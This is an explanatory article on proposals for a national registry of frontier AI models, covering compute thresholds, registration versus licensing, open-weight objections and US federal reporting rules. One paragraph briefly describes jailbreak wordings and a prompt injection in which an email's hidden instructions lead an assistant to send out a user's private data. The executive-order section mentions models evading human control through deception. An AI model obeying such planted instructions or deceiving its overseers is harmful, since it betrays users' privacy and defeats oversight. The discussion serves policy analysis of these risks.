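# Proposals for a national registry of frontier AI models

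## The 2023 call for a national registry and how it would work

A national registry of frontier AI models would be a government record of the most capable AI models and the companies responsible for them. Developers would be legally required to register their models, much as new companies must register. Three authors proposed such a registry in July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT, in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Related requirements have since appeared in a presidential executive order, New York law and federal bills.

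A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the most capable one yet deployed. The term marks a moving position, so every law or proposal has to say where its own line runs. Many draw it in training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI development, gives the usual rule of thumb for models that produce text:

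training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a small piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer runs through the data more than once, the total rises in proportion. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters are counted.

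For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is about the same size. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023 and the yardstick for that year's proposal, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the example model took about 1.7 times as much compute. The GPT-4 figure is rough because outsiders have only secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

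Reporting, registration and licensing impose different legal requirements. A reporting duty obliges a company to send the government specified information, whether or not a register exists. Registration obliges it to enter a model, or itself, in an official record, without first meeting a safety standard. Licensing obliges it to get permission, granted on conditions, before it builds or releases the model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls licensing "approval regulation", under which companies must demonstrate safety through extensive testing before regulators let them market a product, as drug makers do. If the official does nothing, a company with only a reporting duty can carry on regardless and a registrant can carry on once its entry is in, but a licence applicant has to wait. Actual schemes can blur these distinctions. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence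 and colleagues, 2023) defines registration as giving regulators information about a system, "possibly accompanied by bans on use of unregistered models", and such a ban brings registration close to licensing.

### The commentary of 12 July 2023

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) started from the premise that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about generative models, and that the companies could only guess what their rivals had built. Gillian Hadfield held a chair in technology and society at the University of Toronto and had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was Carnegie's president and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly had founded the publisher O'Reilly Media.

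In the first of the 2023 proposal's three steps, governments would set a threshold based on size (parameters or training compute) and capabilities "near and slightly above" those of GPT-4. In the United States, a secure office could run the registry from within the Department of Commerce, which handles technology standards and export controls, the Department of Energy, which monitors AI safety, or the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for critical infrastructure. According to the proposal, existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow a start without new legislation.

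Developers above the threshold would then have to give the registry a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would keep the model itself and the data files. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would bring substantial penalties and, at a minimum, de-registration.

The last step would enforce the scheme by making it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. The ban would apply to customers as well as developers, whether they were companies, individuals or government bodies. If the registration requirement covered the successor to GPT-4, for example, nobody could lawfully use that model until OpenAI had registered it. De-registering a model would therefore take it off the market.

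The 2023 proposal gave several reasons for a registry. Knowing who is building what would help officials enforce existing laws, such as export limits and the ban on biological weapons. Running the registry would build expertise inside government. The proposal also argued, on grounds of legitimacy, that executives who are legally accountable to their shareholders should not be the only ones deciding how fast such a technology rolls out and what tests should come before deployment.

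They also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, since those who avoid such a light requirement merit a closer look from law enforcement. This is the weakest of the reasons. It works when a developer has customers who can ask for proof of registration, but a registry will not reveal a group that trains a large model in secret for its own use. Officials would need some other source of information to find such a group, and the commentary proposes none.

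Hadfield and colleagues cited as precedents the registration of corporations, which helps others trust that they are not dealing with a sham, and of securities broker-dealers, firms that handle nuclear materials and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. They contrasted their plan with the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which would have required developers of models like those behind ChatGPT to enter details in a public database and meet other obligations. Under the Carnegie plan, only governments would see the required disclosures, which they would have to keep confidential to protect trade secrets, and registration would "not necessarily entail any other substantive requirements at this point".

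The most technical objections concerned the threshold. Cuéllar, who had co-written the registry proposal, was also one of the eleven authors of a critique, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). They argued that there is no agreed measure for a test of capabilities, and that a model below the threshold today may cross it later, when someone fine-tunes it, prompts it more cleverly or connects it to software tools. A test of size is easier to apply but may miss capable models, because better methods give smaller models similar abilities. Any threshold also invites evasion. Nvidia responded to American export controls by designing chips that fell just below the performance limit. In their 2023 brief, Guha and colleagues suggested that a developer could similarly build several models below the compute threshold and combine their outputs.

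Data published since then show how quickly a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, wrote that one site could complete more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month, and expected that figure to more than double by the end of 2026. A threshold just above GPT-4 would have covered a handful of companies when the commentary appeared, but if left unchanged, it would now cover many models that nobody would call frontier.

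### The design of 2024

The commentary was a few pages long. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked it up into a full design for the research group Convergence Analysis. Hadfield was a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated. As an example of a threshold they suggested that a developer should have to register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

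- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the figure in President Biden's executive order of October 2023;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk area such as biological weapons, nuclear technology or cyber-attacks, or if the model demonstrably makes harm in such an area easier.

The model in the worked example would fall below the first three thresholds, with about a third of the compute, 15 per cent of the tokens and 40 per cent of the parameters. To reach 10^26 FLOP at the same size, its developer would need to train it on roughly 42 trillion tokens. The thresholds were set to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and to catch the next generation. In Epoch AI's data, the first model past 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch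 AI expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The four disclosures proposed in 2023 grew into a long form. A developer would give its legal identity and contact details, the model's total and active parameters, and the training compute, including fine-tuning, with figures accurate to within 10 per cent. It would state the type of training data and the amount to within 5 per cent. It would outline the architecture, the security measures around the model, the main uses and the monitoring after release. It would also share the results of any safety tests it had run, though the registry would not prescribe any. The form would omit the exact location of data centres, because a leak could help saboteurs find them.

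The 2023 proposal's summary lists the provenance of training data among the registry's contents, but its detailed recommendation leaves out the data's source and copyright status, at least at first. The proposal notes that questions about these expose companies to lawsuits and would provoke resistance. Leaving them out is a real concession, because outsiders can hardly reconstruct where the data came from.

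McKernon and colleagues argued for their proposal mainly by comparing it with existing registries. American food facilities register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), giving little more than names, addresses and product categories. The European chemicals regulation REACH covers every substance that a firm makes or imports above one tonne a year, and requires toxicological data. Laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins must say who has access to them, and officials inspect the premises and run background checks on key staff. The comparison supports the proposal less than they want it to, since the stricter registries do much more than record information, though frontier AI does look oddly unexamined next to these fields.

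The other main choice was when to require registration. Pesticide makers register before manufacture begins, and builders of nuclear plants submit to review from the design stage. The 2024 design requires registration only before a developer gives members of the public access to a model. It concedes that a model can do harm earlier, through theft or through loss of control in testing, but rejects earlier registration on the grounds that filings would be less reliable and would burden laboratories with paperwork for models they never release. This leaves a considerable gap, because the 2023 commentary called for governments to learn who is training the most advanced models, and a developer that keeps such a model for its own staff would have nothing to file.

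To limit the work, developers could group similar models into a family and file a complete entry only when a new version exceeds the previous best by some margin, such as 20 per cent, or after a set number of years. They would check their entries twice a year. Companies that fail to register would pay fines in proportion to turnover, but the main pressure would come from customers, who would have to verify that any model above the threshold is on the register. Banks and employers already have similar duties: banks must establish who their customers are, and employers must check that a recruit may legally work. A public search page would show only whether a model is registered.

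A rule that registry figures be accurate to within 10 per cent works only if someone can measure them, and the 2023 proposal left audits of developers to a later stage. Guha and colleagues warned that regulators can check some claims about AI systems only through in-depth audits, which they may lack the power or the staff to conduct. They cited the American register of clinical trials, where a study found almost 55 per cent of the sampled trials in breach of reporting rules. The law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. Guha and colleagues still saw a use for a modest registry, which would give every model a fixed identity so that reports of accidents from different places could be matched to the system that caused them.

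### Visibility as the reason for the threshold

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, forthcoming in PNAS, restated the proposal and gave it a firmer basis. Her central concept is legibility, a term from the political scientist James Scott for how far a state can see who is doing what in its territory. Land registers and legal surnames made people legible to tax collectors, and car and company registration serve a similar purpose today. On this account, the line near GPT-4 marked the point where government could no longer see who was doing what, rather than the point where models become dangerous. Hadfield writes that she and her co-authors always expected the line to move.

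This answers part of the criticism of thresholds, because a threshold that isn't meant to track risk can't be faulted for failing to do so. Nor does the state first have to settle the dispute between scientists who fear catastrophe from AI and those who find the fear ridiculous. But a threshold meant to show what is new should rise with the frontier, while one meant to catch dangerous abilities should fall, because the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps shrinking. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that it halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, what took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would take about a sixteenth of that or less three years later. Hadfield accepts that smaller models may turn out to need regulation and suggests the registry would help governments discover this, but it could do so only indirectly, since those models would not be in it.

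The disclosures required in the 2026 version are close to those of 2023 and again include the sources of the training data. The 2026 version puts more emphasis on buyers, and commercial purchasers who failed to verify a model's registration would face penalties. This would spread enforcement across the market and also reach foreign developers, since an unregistered model would have no lawful business customers. In Hadfield's words, "registration becomes a requirement of market access, as a practical matter".

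Registration would also let the government stop the use of a model if a serious risk comes to light. Once the government suspends the registration, buyers' checks would fail and use of the model would stop. For this to work quickly, a customer's software might have to confirm the registration each time it calls the model. Hadfield leaves that technical question for later, along with the legal question of whether the check should apply when a business runs a model only for internal processes.

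### Is this licensing under another name?

All three texts present registration as something less than licensing. McKernon and colleagues were the most explicit. They argued that a registry should carry no licensing requirements or mandatory standards, because the science of testing AI models is too immature for anyone to know which standards to impose. They described licensing schemes as rules that decide who may engage in an activity, take effect before a product reaches the market, and include a way to remove it if it fails to meet the requirements. The registry would also take effect before release, and its ban on unregistered use would remove a product from the market, but it would set no requirements that a model could fail to meet.

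That is a substantial difference, provided the registrar has to accept any complete and honest filing. Corporations are the best precedent. A business must register to operate as a corporation, but registration involves no official judgement on whether the business is a good idea. It is fair to say that the proposed registry would work the same way, with entry open to anyone who fills in the form.

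None of the three texts, however, requires the registrar to accept a complete filing or sets a deadline for doing so. "Known capabilities" is a vague phrase, so an official who finds the description inadequate can keep asking for more while the model stays off the market. The developer is then waiting for permission, even if the statute calls the process registration. Guha and colleagues defined licensing by the review and deliberation that come before the grant, and registration as closer to ticking a box, but added that the distinction is "often blurry". They gave the example of pesticides, which American manufacturers must "register" with the Environmental Protection Agency, which decides on approval after weighing costs and benefits in detail. Hadfield lists pesticides, along with cars and securities, among her precedents for registration. Guha and colleagues also observed that disclosure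 duties operate as a licensing scheme or a ban if they are expensive enough, and the 2024 form is already much longer than the four items of 2023.

China has had a register of algorithms since 2021. According to McKernon and colleagues, providers file basic data and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The state later added a separate track for large models. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), providers must now pass verification and audits led by officials before entering the market, and a 2025 national security standard serves in practice as the benchmark for registering a large model. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 entities. China's political aims differ from those of the Carnegie proposal, so its register does not predict what an American one would become, but it shows that a government can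 require approval under a system it still calls registration.

The power to suspend is harder to defend as mere registration. Suspending a model over a false or incomplete filing is defensible, because the developer can correct the filing. Hadfield's off-switch goes further. In her example, one developer discloses dangerous capabilities that other developers have not yet evaluated. The government could then suspend models whose makers had told it everything they knew. It would be judging those models too dangerous to sell, and so applying a safety standard that no developer could have read in advance. In that respect a registrant is worse off than a licence holder, who at least knows the conditions.

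Her best reply would be that this resembles a product recall, since a state can order a dangerous product off the market without ever having licensed its sale. The comparison is fair, but a recall power needs a legal ground, a burden of proof and a way to challenge the order in court, and the 2026 paper includes none of these. As proposed, the government could therefore remove almost any model from the market, though it would have little control over which models enter it.

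Neither proposal ruled out a later move to licensing. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing for uses such as managing the power grid. McKernon and colleagues denied that the registry was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but listed licensing systems, tiered access and mandatory off-switches among the things it could make possible. A government can consistently create a registry first and decide later how to use it, but developers who distrust that later decision have reason to resist registration, and assurances about intent will not help much. A statute could help by requiring the registry to accept complete filings within a fixed time, allowing suspension only for false or missing information, and creating a separate emergency power, subject to the courts, for models that prove dangerous.

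## Registration, licensing and the open-source objections of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published six days before the registry commentary, set out a wider plan for governing the most capable models, which extended to government licences. Four of the paper's 24 authors, including Hadfield, listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and research institutes. According to a note on the first page, authorship did not mean agreement with every claim, so the paper's proposals cannot be taken as the companies' positions or, strictly, as Hadfield's.

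Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model by danger, as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety. Some of them would have preferred to define it by novelty, as Hadfield's registry does, because a regulator could then tell which projects the rules covered without first judging how dangerous they were.

### The case for licences

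Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but specific skills can improve abruptly. The white paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Sceptics had attributed these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. Users also discover abilities after release, sometimes just by asking a model to reason step by step.

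"Frontier AI Regulation", a paper published in July 2023, identified three problems for regulators: unexpected capabilities, safe deployment and proliferation. Safe deployment is difficult because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the training. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the user's private data. Meta's LLaMA model is an example of proliferation. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA into a rough imitation of ChatGPT.

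The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that rules for hospitals, banks or power stations would not be enough. No regulator can list in advance everyone who will use a general-purpose model, and copies may be impossible to recall by the time somebody finds a dangerous ability. The paper proposed safety standards, ways for government to see what developers were doing, and means of making developers comply. The standards would include risk assessments and testing by outside experts. The paper also said that a developer unable to control a severe risk should withhold the model and consider deleting it.

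The proposals for giving regulators visibility into AI development come closest to a registry. The abstract lists "registration and reporting requirements", but the discussion of visibility describes four sources of information and no register. Companies could make voluntary disclosures under an official framework. Governments could make disclosure compulsory, as American securities law has done for listed companies since 1934. Regulators or outside firms could audit developers against established safety frameworks, and the law could protect employees who report dangers to the authorities. Because the information would be valuable to thieves and hostile states, agencies should collect only what they clearly need, limit how long they keep it and restrict access to it. The Carnegie commentary soon proposed a register, but left audits for later.

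The mildest option for securing compliance was voluntary certification. A stricter option was to let a supervisory authority name offenders publicly, fine them or bar them from the market. These penalties would follow a breach, whereas a deployment licence would require developers to meet the safety standards before releasing a model, as is done with medicines.

The paper suggested that a licence for development might be needed as well, because thieves can take a model before its release, and companies use models internally and have hired testers try them long before the public sees them. Conditions might include protection against theft, a log of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. This reasoning counts against the 2024 registry design, which applies only once the public has access to a model.

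Approval at the development stage is unusual. The two main examples given were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and the American programme for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The registry commentary also cites the pathogen programme, but as a precedent for registration. Both uses are accurate, because the programme is officially called "registration" but is a licensing scheme in most respects.

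Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, found medicine-style approval a poor fit for frontier AI if governments apply it simplistically, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can put probabilities on many of the risks. Unlike a pill, a model changes after approval whenever someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of data) or gives it a new tool.

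The white paper's first appendix gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of an initial threshold, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The paper estimates that the computing for such a run would cost around $100 million or more, so any developer above the threshold could afford to comply. It suggests that the threshold might fall over time by a formula to allow for better methods.

They thought licences made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. For the models of 2023, they thought licences could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, but work on standards and visibility could start at once. They also warned that regulation can entrench incumbents, that licences could concentrate power in the companies holding them, and that officials who lack expertise are prone to regulatory capture, in which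 regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Their remedies, which included subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before regulators could take jobs in the industry, were modest given that the licensing body could block the industry's most valuable products.

### Who asked for licences in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke the licence, as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. His written evidence was looser. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for building and releasing models above a threshold of capability. He expected companies under either kind of rule to meet safety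 standards, which made his version of registration a form of licensing. Two months later, Hadfield and her colleagues used "registration" to mean submitting a form that nobody could fail, but anyone who had learned the word from Altman had good reason to distrust it.

Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and built its supercomputer, followed on 25 May with a call for licences for the most powerful models and for the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). Microsoft's policy paper, *Governing AI*, proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure such as electricity grids should run only in licensed facilities, whose operators could step in if the software's own safety brakes failed. Microsoft rents out data centres and so had an obvious interest in such a rule, although it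 said that infrastructure operators could build and license their own facilities.

In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, proposed a legislative framework that included licences under an independent oversight body. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported the framework. By then the registry was the mildest of the prominent American proposals, and critics of licensing seldom treated it as a separate idea.

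### Concentration and capture

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, reviewed drafts of *Frontier AI Regulation* before its release, and one of its authors helped him sharpen his criticism. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) compared general-purpose models to computers and pens, since nobody can guarantee that any of them will never do harm. He argued that a regulator who insists on that guarantee must keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Staff at a few companies would then have the unrestricted version and could use it to build the next one faster. Everyone else who cared about money or power would try to train or steal one. Howard thought that this imbalance could destroy a society.

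A month earlier, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) had described more everyday dangers. If thousands of applications run on the same model, one security flaw exposes them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same software, they may all reject the same person. A handful of companies would also gain great influence over what people may say to a chatbot and what they come to believe.

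This is a strong objection to licensing. It has much less force against a registry without standards, because a company that has filed its form may still publish its weights, and a developer that can spend $100 million on a training run can afford staff to file the form. The power to suspend a model is the exception, since officials could use it to favour one company over another. Concentration also has causes other than regulation, and licensing did not produce the growing "power imbalance" that Howard warned of in June 2026. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he complained that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier AI research while threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same.

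Critics also worried about regulatory capture. Howard expected a licensing board to have the final say over who could build the most powerful technology in the world, so control of the board would be enormously valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI companies' lobbying for licences could already count as capture. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing, which makes the suspicion reasonable, although a rule that suits incumbents may still be a good one. American law would give developers some protection against a biased board. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, procedural due process requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

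A registrar who must accept every complete filing has little opportunity to favour particular companies. Howard himself gave one of the better arguments for such an office when he wrote that decision makers without a deep understanding of AI have little choice but to defer to industry. The registry was meant to build that understanding, though officials would learn from documents that the companies wrote. Guha and colleagues preferred compulsory reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials check the companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff.

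### Enforcement, and regulating use instead

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licences would fail to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, because malicious developers would not apply for them. Governments could require data centres to report large training jobs, but as training became cheaper, the surveillance would have to reach ever smaller operations. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the day, would cost less than $1 million to train. Its training used 384 chips for 60 days, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly prices they cite, so their estimate is near the low end of that range. They concluded that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most. Howard added that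 gamers could pool their computers over the internet to train a large model, though he admitted that this would be difficult to organise.

This objection also counts against registration, which has the same weakness. But it matters less there, because a registry isn't meant to stop anyone from building a model. As costs fall, more people can build models with abilities that were once at the frontier, but a threshold that moves with the frontier still covers only the few most expensive projects. Anderljung and colleagues accepted the wider point that if millions of people could one day build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how the models are used and prepare defences.

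The critics' two objections, that licences would be unenforceable and that they would shut out competitors, are also in tension, because a licence that nobody can enforce should not be able to keep anyone out. Both can hold if licences deter law-abiding newcomers but not criminals or foreign states. That is plausible, but it is a narrower claim than either objection alone.

Howard proposed regulating what people do with models instead. He argued that a trained model is a mathematical function and can't harm anyone until somebody uses it. He would hold people liable for the harm they do with AI, secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and make operators disclose any connection between AI and sensitive infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in March 2024. *AI safety is not a model property* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) reports that they compared a model that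 nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

The white paper replied that sector regulators cannot supervise criminals and hostile governments, and that a model can be stolen before it has any legitimate users. Hadfield has since compared AI to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating large developers instead of models or uses.

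On disclosure, the critics were closer to the registry proposal than their language suggests. Howard approved of requiring developers to say how they built their models, which he compared to nutrition labels on food. Sixteen days after the post against licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that generative AI companies "must publish transparency reports". But they wanted users and researchers to have the information, while under the registry only officials would see it. Hadfield answers that public disclosure can go ahead under separate rules. That is fair, but she still has to explain why disclosure to government should come first.

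### Open-weight models

The sharpest dispute in 2023 was over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anderljung and colleagues valued open release in general, but suggested holding back potentially dangerous models until developers could show that deployment was safe. Howard thought that no open-weight frontier model could meet that condition, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it for any purpose.

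Later that year more than 1,800 people signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, organised by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. They included Narayanan, Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor. The signatories rejected the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm, and warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. The statement mentions neither licensing nor registration, but it favours helping regulators "adopt tools to monitor large scale AI systems", and a registry would arguably serve that purpose. Tim O'Reilly, who had called for a national registry only months earlier, also signed and apparently saw no contradiction.

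The critics' later statements show no change of position. In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) urged the White House and Congress to exercise "great caution" over regulating the publication of open models. In 2026, Howard still wanted to open up AI development and "democratize it as much as possible". In a 2026 paper, Hadfield counts LeCun among those sure that regulation will needlessly hold back innovation, though the article she cites for this dates from June 2023.

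Hadfield largely set the open-weight problem aside in the same paper, on the grounds that such models are "considerably smaller than GPT4" and so fall below the frontier. That is wrong by training compute, the most common measure. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, used about 1.8 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Hadfield may have meant parameter count, but OpenAI has not published that number for GPT-4. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt the Meta model, which used an estimated 38 per cent of that compute. But a registry that starts just above GPT-4, as hers does, would have had to deal with open-weight models since 2024.

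Suppose an American hospital group downloads a large foreign model that nobody has registered. The developer has sold nothing and may have no office in the United States. A duty on purchasers to check the register may not apply to the hospital group, which didn't buy the model and uses it only internally. A cloud company that runs the model for paying customers is easier to reach, but it can't complete the form because it doesn't know what data the developer used. A workable law would probably make the original developer register wherever it does business, and would accept a shorter entry from a commercial host when the developer is out of reach, but the 2026 paper includes no such rule.

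Modified copies are harder to regulate. If a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^26, someone who downloads it could train it with another 1.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The second party would then own a model above the threshold, having supplied a seventh of the compute and knowing little about the earlier training. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested minimal requirements for anyone publishing a model within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold, which here means from 10^25 or even 10^24 FLOP upwards. That would extend the rules to models smaller than GPT-4, many of them from the developers whom a high threshold was supposed to spare. It would still miss some cheap but important changes. The $600 adaptation of LLaMA added almost nothing to the model's compute, and fine-tuning that removes a model's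 safeguards need not cost more.

Suspension works well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off every user at once. For a published model, suspension would bind businesses that check the register and the cloud companies that serve them, which would still be useful because it would remove most of the lawful commercial market. But copies on private machines would keep working, including those held by the people the government most wanted to stop. Even an honest buyer might not recognise a suspended model under a new name. The registry could store a digital fingerprint of the weights, but any further training changes the fingerprint.

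Anderljung and colleagues concluded that a developer who wants to be able to withdraw a model quickly should not publish its weights until doing so looks sufficiently safe. If a government made this compulsory, officials would decide before release which models people may publish. A register can record that an open-weight model exists and who made it, but a state that wants a reliable way to shut such models down has to license their release.

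## Federal reporting duties from 2023 to their revocation in 2025

Compulsory federal reporting on frontier models began with Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) listed OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies affected. The order did not create a registry or require companies to get permission to continue development.

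The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

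Nobody can apply such a test before a model exists, so the order relied on training compute until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The lower threshold fits the definition badly, because a model trained almost entirely on genetic sequences hardly works across a wide range of contexts.

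Companies above the threshold had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until official testing guidance appeared, this meant the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests.

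Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report each cluster's location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. The duty covered any cluster in a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at full capacity, or about five weeks at a third of capacity. This duty partly made up for a weakness of the registry proposal, since even a group that trains a large model in secret needs hardware that someone owns. But the owner did not have to report who was using the machines.

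The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of how well American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Officials may not publish confidential information obtained this way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

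### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The bureau sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at a Stanford University event.

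On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would make reporting on AI automatic and permanent (Federal Register, 2024). It had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994 (Bullock, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, 2024). Such surveys normally end in a single report on the state of an industry. Under the governing regulations, nobody has to report until the bureau asks, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024).

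Notifications would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering the following six months. A company planning to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 September would have to list it by 15 April, in the notification covering plans up to 15 October, giving the government four and a half months' notice. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any request for clarification. Once it had no more large runs or new clusters to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

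The questions had to cover the subjects named in the order but could also cover others. BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and left biological models to a separate survey. For computing clusters, it raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre.

Less obviously, the rule counted the compute in a training run, whereas the order had counted all the compute that went into a model. If a second developer trains a published model a little further and takes it past 10^26, the model passes the order's threshold, but neither run passes the rule's. However, BIS defined a run loosely enough that the two might have counted as one. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) criticized the definition as unclear.

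The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 "well-resourced technology companies" and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The table compares the rule with the registry that Hadfield and her colleagues proposed in 2023 and later developed.

| | Proposed federal rule (2024) | Proposed registry (2023 to 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | American companies and citizens, permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States, if they plan a large training run or acquire a large cluster | Developers of models above a threshold, at first set near GPT-4; the 2026 version reaches foreign developers through their business customers |
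| What | Notice of the activity, then answers about training, security, model weights, red-team results and other safety matters | Model size, training methods, training data and known capabilities |
| When | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Before deployment; in the 2024 design, before public access, with checks twice a year |
| Who may see it | The government, unless the president decides that secrecy harms national defence | The government; the 2024 design adds a public page showing only whether a model is registered |
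| An unreported model | Remains lawful to sell and use, but a wilful failure to report is a crime | Is unlawful to deploy or use |

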